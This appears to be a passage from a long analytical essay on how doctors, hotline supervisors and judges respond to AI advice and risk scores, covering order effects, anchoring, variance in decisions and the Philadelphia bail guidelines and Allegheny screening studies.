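Unlike the radiologists, these physicians often changed their minds. Those who answered first scored 75 percent before seeing the analysis. After they saw it, their marks for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Evidently, committing to an answer first does not always make people less willing to change it. The physicians received reasons as well as a verdict, and the instructions required them to reconsider. Either could explain why they differed from the radiologists.

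The physicians' initial diagnoses also influenced the model's advice. In a sample of cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the model had received them, but only 3 percent when it had not. Some physicians were therefore getting their own opinions back as advice. A risk score computed only from records avoids this problem because the official's opinion is not an input.

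In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who made a diagnosis before using the AI ended up closer to its answers than those who used it throughout, the opposite of the order effect among radiologists. But the study had only 11 physicians. All five who diagnosed first were specialists, while three of the other six were residents, so seniority could account for the difference.

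Other work measures how far experts move without comparing the two orders. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compares pathology experts' independent estimates with those they made with AI advice. The experts gave the advice a weight of about half, so one who estimated 40 and saw an AI estimate of 60 would typically settle near 50. They moved toward the advice whether it would improve their estimate or make it worse, and they moved further under time pressure. The study calls this anchoring, though averaging the two estimates is sensible if the expert and the AI are about equally accurate.

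### Committing first at a hotline or in court

Recording a view first protects a supervisor from bad advice but may also stop her from taking good advice. Suppose a supervisor working alone would make the wrong decision on 20 of 100 reports. A tool's recommendation conflicts with her view on 18 reports, and the tool is right about 12 of them. If she sees the recommendation first and follows it in half of these conflicts, she corrects 6 mistakes and makes 3 new ones, leaving 17 wrong decisions. If she records her view first and then follows the recommendation in only one-sixth of the conflicts, she corrects 2 mistakes and makes 1 new one, leaving 19.

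With a worse tool, which is right about only 6 of the 18, the result reverses. She makes 23 mistakes if she sees the recommendation first and 21 if she commits first. So the better order depends largely on whether she or the tool is usually right when they disagree. It also depends on whether committing first makes her better at telling good advice from bad, which the example assumes it does not.

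Applying the medical results to hotlines and courts is risky. A radiologist who disagrees with a flag can look at the X-ray again and perhaps see what she missed. A screener can reread a file, but it can't show her what will happen to the child. She may therefore have less evidence to dispute a score that contradicts her, or she may find the score easier to explain away. Teams in Douglas County often explained away scores that contradicted a view they had already reached, but Eiermann and colleagues had no recordings of teams that saw the score first, so seeing it later may not have been the reason.

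The Colombian trial also suggests that the two changed decisions in the Douglas County transcripts could understate the score's influence. Teams that expected to see a score may have discussed reports more carefully beforehand, and a count of later revisions would miss that. A judge who works alone may respond less to the expectation of a score, because she has no colleagues to compare her judgment with it.

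Allegheny's screeners already commit to part of their view by rating a report by hand before they run the tool. Supervisors may find it harder to overrule a screener's recommendation than a machine's advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers of mammograms had about twice the odds of correcting a mistaken first reading when it came from an AI rather than a human. Having screeners commit first could therefore protect them from being misled by a bad score, but supervisors may then fail to correct the screeners' own mistakes.

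The trials in Dane County, Utah and Colorado varied whether officials could see a score, not when they saw it, so they don't show how officials respond to a score that arrives after they have formed a view. Berk's late forecasts don't show this either, because they arrived after the parole hearing instead of between a first and a final decision. BancaMia's committees provide closer evidence because they made real decisions, but they judged loan applications and rejected almost none.

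A hotline could run a similar trial with four groups of reports. Supervisors would see no score in the first group, see it at the start in the second, and see it after recording a decision in the third. In the fourth, they would record a provisional decision and then confirm or change it without ever seeing a score. The fourth group would show how much of any change came from having to decide twice. Later hospital records, like those Grimon and Mills used, could help show whether the scores that supervisors disregarded after deciding first were accurate.

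## Whether visible scores make decisions more consistent

Whether the county investigates a family can depend on which supervisor takes the report. Haim and Vaithianathan argue that such dependence undermines an agency's legitimacy, and some agencies adopt scores partly to reduce it. Supervisors who all see the same score should, in theory, make more similar decisions.

Consistency between supervisors is different from agreement with the score. Suppose two supervisors consider the same 100 reports, and each agrees with the score on 80. They never disagree with each other if they depart from the score on the same 20 reports, but they disagree on 40 if there is no overlap between the reports on which they depart from it.

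### How to divide up the differences

One way to measure how much decisions differ is to count each investigation as 1 and each closed report as 0, and calculate the variance. If an office investigates a share p of its reports, the variance is p × (1 − p). For an office that investigates 48 percent, that is 0.48 × 0.52, or about 0.25.

The total variance in decisions depends only on the investigation rate. If the office still investigates 48 percent of reports after it introduces a score, the total stays the same, however much the staff now agree with one another, but the sizes of its parts can change. The score accounts for one part, because staff investigate high-scoring families more often. Another part comes from differences between supervisors, because some are stricter than others or use the score differently. The remainder comes from everything else, including the allegation itself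 and whether the supervisor was tired.

In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, showing the score raised the investigation rate from 60 to 72 percent for the 200 highest-scoring reports and lowered it from 45 to 42 percent for the other 800. The variance that follows these two score groups is the average squared distance between each group's rate and the overall 48 percent:

score hidden: 0.2 × 0.12² + 0.8 × 0.03² = 0.0036

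score visible: 0.2 × 0.24² + 0.8 × 0.06² = 0.0144

As a share of the total variance, that is an increase from about 1.4 percent to 5.8 percent. Such shares are usually small for yes-or-no decisions. Even if the office investigated all 200 of the highest-scoring families and 35 percent of the others, the difference between the two groups would account for only 27 percent of the variance.

The total variance in release decisions is larger the closer the release rate is to 50 percent. In the Utah trial, the rate rose from 18.3 to 23.6 percent when judges could see the score, which alone raises the total variance by about a fifth. This increase doesn't mean that the judges became less consistent.

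Researchers estimate how much decisions depend on who makes them by comparing officials' rates on similar cases, and they have to allow for chance. A supervisor whose true rate is 48 percent will typically have an observed rate about 7 percentage points above or below that in a batch of 50 reports. If the observed rates across many such supervisors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation of their true rates is therefore only about 7.

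The remainder is harder to interpret because it includes both noise and every good reason for treating two families with the same score differently. In *Better Together?*, the benefit of showing the score seems to have come from better choices among children with similar scores, and that improvement is all part of the remainder. Separating noise from good reasons would require several people to make a decision on the same report independently.

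### When only some people follow the score

A visible score can make officials less consistent with each other if some follow it and others don't. Suppose two supervisors handle the 1,000 reports, 500 each, with the same mix of scores. Without the score, both investigate 60 percent of the highest-scoring families and 45 percent of the others. When the score is shown, the first supervisor follows it and her rates change to 84 and 39 percent, while the second ignores it and has the same rates as before. The office's average rates are then 72 and 42 percent, as in the original example.

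| Part of the variance | Score hidden | Score visible |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the score | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| Follows who decides | 0% | 1.4% |
| Remainder | 98.6% | 92.8% |

A high-scoring family used to have a 60 percent chance of an investigation with either supervisor. Now the chance is 84 percent with one and still 60 percent with the other. A manager who compared the supervisors' overall rates would miss this difference, because each still investigates 48 percent of reports.

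Unequal use of a score can also narrow the differences between decision-makers. Suppose one judge releases 20 percent of defendants, another releases 60 percent, and a tool recommends releasing 60 percent. If the first judge moves halfway towards the recommendations and the second ignores them, the gap between their release rates shrinks from 40 points to 20. But if both judges had started at 40 percent and only one had moved, a gap would have opened. The effect on consistency therefore depends on the judges' initial release rates as well as on who follows the tool.

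This makes the evidence from Kentucky and Virginia hard to interpret. Judges in both states varied widely in how closely they followed their tools, but their decisions may have differed even more before the tools arrived. To tell whether judges became more or less consistent, a study would have to compare how differently they treated similar defendants before and after the tools were introduced.

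Some evidence suggests that judges in different Kentucky counties responded differently to the recommendations. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) cites a 2019 paper by Albright, which found that judges in counties with more white residents were more receptive to recommendations to release low-risk defendants. Judges also overrode the recommended release more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Racial disparities among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants grew, even though the policy recommended the same treatment for both groups.

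Differences in how counties respond can produce such a disparity even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two counties both waive money bail for 40 percent of defendants. The first has 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and the second has 40 white and 60 Black defendants. If a new recommendation raises the waiver rate to 60 percent in the first county and 45 percent in the second, the overall rate becomes 55 percent for white defendants and 49 percent for Black defendants, creating a gap of about 6 points where there was none before.

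### Sixteen judges in Philadelphia

*Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail* (Goldkamp and Gottfredson, 1984), a National Institute of Justice report, describes the most direct test of whether guidance makes officials more consistent. The test took place in Philadelphia's Municipal Court, where the researchers' earlier study of 4,800 bail decisions had found striking disparities between judges. A committee of the court's judges worked with the researchers on voluntary guidelines.

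The guidelines were a grid with 15 levels of charge seriousness and five groups for the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. Each cell suggested a decision, such as release without money bail for the least serious charges at every level of risk, or bail of $3,000 to $10,000 for the most serious charges in the highest risk group. To set the suggested amounts, the committee started with what judges had set for similar defendants in the past and adjusted it based on how often those defendants had missed court, been rearrested or stayed in jail. A judge could depart from the grid but was supposed to note the reason.

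From January 1981 to March 1982, eight randomly chosen judges used the guidelines and another eight decided bail as usual. Goldkamp and Gottfredson randomised judges instead of cases because a judge who had used the guidelines in one case might remember them in the next. They collected 120 cases from each judge, 20 at each of six charge levels, or 1,920 in total. Staff filled in the guidelines worksheet for every defendant, and clerks kept it from the control group. The researchers could therefore see how far both groups' decisions departed from the guidelines' suggestions.

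Goldkamp and Gottfredson concluded that the guidelines made bail more consistent and equitable while limiting misconduct among released defendants. They looked at how widely bail amounts varied among defendants facing similar charges and among those in the same part of the grid. The court's president judge wrote that the improvement in consistency was "crystal clear", and the court adopted the guidelines for all its judges in spring 1982.

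The judges were chosen at random, which makes the evidence much stronger than if only enthusiasts had used the guidelines. Some judges thought anything that might help was worth trying, while others mistrusted statistics or complained that a computer would soon be setting bail.

But eight judges per group is few for studying differences between judges. If the control group happened to include two unusually strict judges, its decisions would vary more even if the guidelines had no effect. By a standard test, the variance in judges' average strictness would have to be about five times as large in one group as in the other before chance became an unlikely explanation. Each group had 960 cases, but that only partly solves the problem because cases from the same judge are not independent. The earlier study of the same court is a useful check because it shows how judges set bail before anyone had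 the grid.

Judges in the experiment also saw more than a risk group. They were shown the seriousness of the charge and a suggested amount of bail, which is the part most likely to make bail more uniform. Bail amounts also have more room to become consistent than yes-or-no decisions. Judges who set anything from $500 to $5,000 for the same offence can all move to around $1,500, which reduces the variance even if average bail stays the same. The Philadelphia result therefore supports giving judges a suggested range, but is weaker evidence that a score from 1 to 20 would make hotline supervisors' decisions more consistent.

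### A claim of less noise

Haim and Vaithianathan write that the tool in the western county they studied seems to allow "more accurate and less noisy decisions", and they conclude that such tools can reduce inconsistent screening. They report no measure of noise to support this. Their evidence mainly concerns whether decisions matched the predicted risk more closely, which is agreement with the score rather than consistency between supervisors.

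Their regressions give a rough idea of how much supervisors differed. In the analysis of 6,845 records, the score bands and use of the tool explain 2.8 percent of the variance in screening decisions, and adding a separate term for each lead supervisor raises this to 7.3 percent. In the analysis of 22,792 records, the same step raises it from 1.6 to 3.3 percent. Extra terms always explain a little variance by chance. After adjusting for that, supervisors account for about 4 percent of the variance in the smaller sample and 1.5 percent in the larger one, which correspond to standard deviations between supervisors of roughly 10 and 6 percentage points.

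These differences are large enough to matter to a family, though some may arise because supervisors handled different reports. They also include decisions made both with and without the score. An appendix charts the variation across supervisors, but the paper gives no number showing whether it was smaller when the score was available.

The researchers could test their claim by calculating each supervisor's screening rate separately for reports with a visible score and similar reports without one. If the score made supervisors more consistent with each other, their rates would be closer together when it was visible, after accounting for chance. This test would work best for supervisors who led both morning and afternoon meetings.

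### Senior and junior screeners facing the same score

Allegheny's hotline provides more detailed evidence on how colleagues differ when they see the same scores. Cheng and Chouldechova analysed 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019, leaving out those that staff had no discretion over. They divided the county's 76 screeners into three groups:

- 11 senior screeners, who had each worked on at least 300 reports before the tool's launch and 300 after it.
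- 16 junior screeners, who started after the launch and had worked on at least 300 reports.
- 49 temporary screeners, a group that included everyone else.

The groups received reports with similar displayed scores, averaging 13.3 for senior screeners and 13.0 for the other two groups. But senior screeners' reports were more likely to go forward at every score. At a score of 13, the gap between senior and junior screeners was about 12 percentage points. Adjusting for the month, the supervisor, the allegations and other details of the report reduced it to about 6 points.

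After three years of working with the same visible score, the groups still differed in their decisions. By a rough calculation from the unadjusted figures, the score accounts for nearly 4 percent of the variance in these decisions and the screener's group for a little over 1 percent. Even the smaller share corresponds to a gap of 12 investigations in every 100 reports with a typical score.

Junior screeners' decisions also followed the score more closely. After full adjustment, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise in the chance of an investigation of 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior ones. As a result, the gap between the groups was widest at low scores. At a score of 1, a junior screener's report was almost 10 percentage points less likely to be investigated than a senior screener's, compared with about 4 percentage points at a score of 20.

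Cheng and Chouldechova consider this consistent with junior screeners relying slightly more on the tool, since senior screeners had learned to do the job without it. That is plausible, but the study has no reports with the score withheld, and junior screeners might have paid more attention to family history even without a score. The temporary screeners also complicate the explanation, because their decisions followed the score about as loosely as the senior screeners' did. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that people who rarely use a tool may also rely on it less, but they could not test this.

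The study also cannot show whether the score narrowed or widened the gap between new and experienced staff, because the junior screeners had no record from before the launch. Comparing new and experienced screeners in a year such as 2014 would show how large any gap was when nobody had a score. Supervisors may also have given experienced staff the more worrying reports. Some told the researchers that they sometimes gave experienced staff more complex cases, and they could have based that choice on a caller's tone or other details missing from the data.

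Staff turnover could make an office look more consistent even if no screener changed how they made decisions. If Allegheny's senior screeners retired and people like the junior screeners replaced them, the gap between the groups would disappear and decisions would follow the score more closely. In a before-and-after study, both changes might look like the tool's growing influence. The office would also have lost the people most inclined to investigate a family with a low score, which could be good or bad depending on how often they were right.

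### When everyone follows a wrong score

Consistency matters partly because it is fair for two families in the same situation to receive the same treatment, whichever supervisor handles their case. But consistency is not much of an improvement if both families receive the wrong treatment.

Showing a score can make decisions more consistent but less accurate. Suppose a data fault gives low scores to 100 families whose children are in danger. Without the scores, each supervisor would mistakenly close 30 of the 100 reports, and the supervisors' mistakes would be unrelated, so any two supervisors would disagree on 42 reports on average. If every supervisor follows the displayed scores, they never disagree, but they close all 100 reports.

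A second opinion would no longer help either, because a colleague who follows the same wrong score will close the same 100 reports. When supervisors make unrelated mistakes, a colleague who reviews the 30 closed reports will catch 21 of them. Similarly, if three later calls about a family go to different supervisors, each with an independent 30 percent chance of closing a report by mistake, the chance that all three do so is under 3 percent. If the fault is still there and they all follow the score, all three will close it.

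Agencies might still reasonably accept shared errors if there are few enough of them. Suppose supervisors working alone misjudge 30 of every 100 reports, and a tool misjudges 10. If everyone follows the tool, the office makes 20 fewer mistakes per 100 reports, but the remaining mistakes fall on the same kinds of family every time. The fault in Allegheny's tool mostly affected families with records on file, so supervisors who always followed the displayed score would have repeatedly overlooked some of the families with the most worrying histories.

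That did not happen, because staff used other information. Cheng and Chouldechova checked whether this was also true of screeners hired after the launch, using the 20 months for which they had both the displayed and the assessed score. Among reports without the "mandatory" flag, they compared those whose displayed score was too low with similar reports for which the same displayed score was correct. Senior screeners were 14 percentage points more likely to send the understated reports forward, junior screeners 15 points and temporary screeners 14. The difference between senior and junior screeners has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the study rules out a large advantage for either group.

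When the low score was wrong, the three groups departed from it to about the same extent. This consistency is more useful than if they had all accepted the score. A manager who judged them only by how closely they followed the displayed score would have counted those departures against them.

The groups also resembled each other when scores were too high, but this is less reassuring because none of them treated unflagged reports with overstated scores clearly differently from reports that correctly showed the same number. One possible reason is that such errors are hard to recognise. Another, suggested by Cheng and Chouldechova, is that staff may care more about avoiding missed cases than about avoiding unnecessary investigations. If staff could not recognise these errors, passing the report to a more experienced colleague would probably not have helped.
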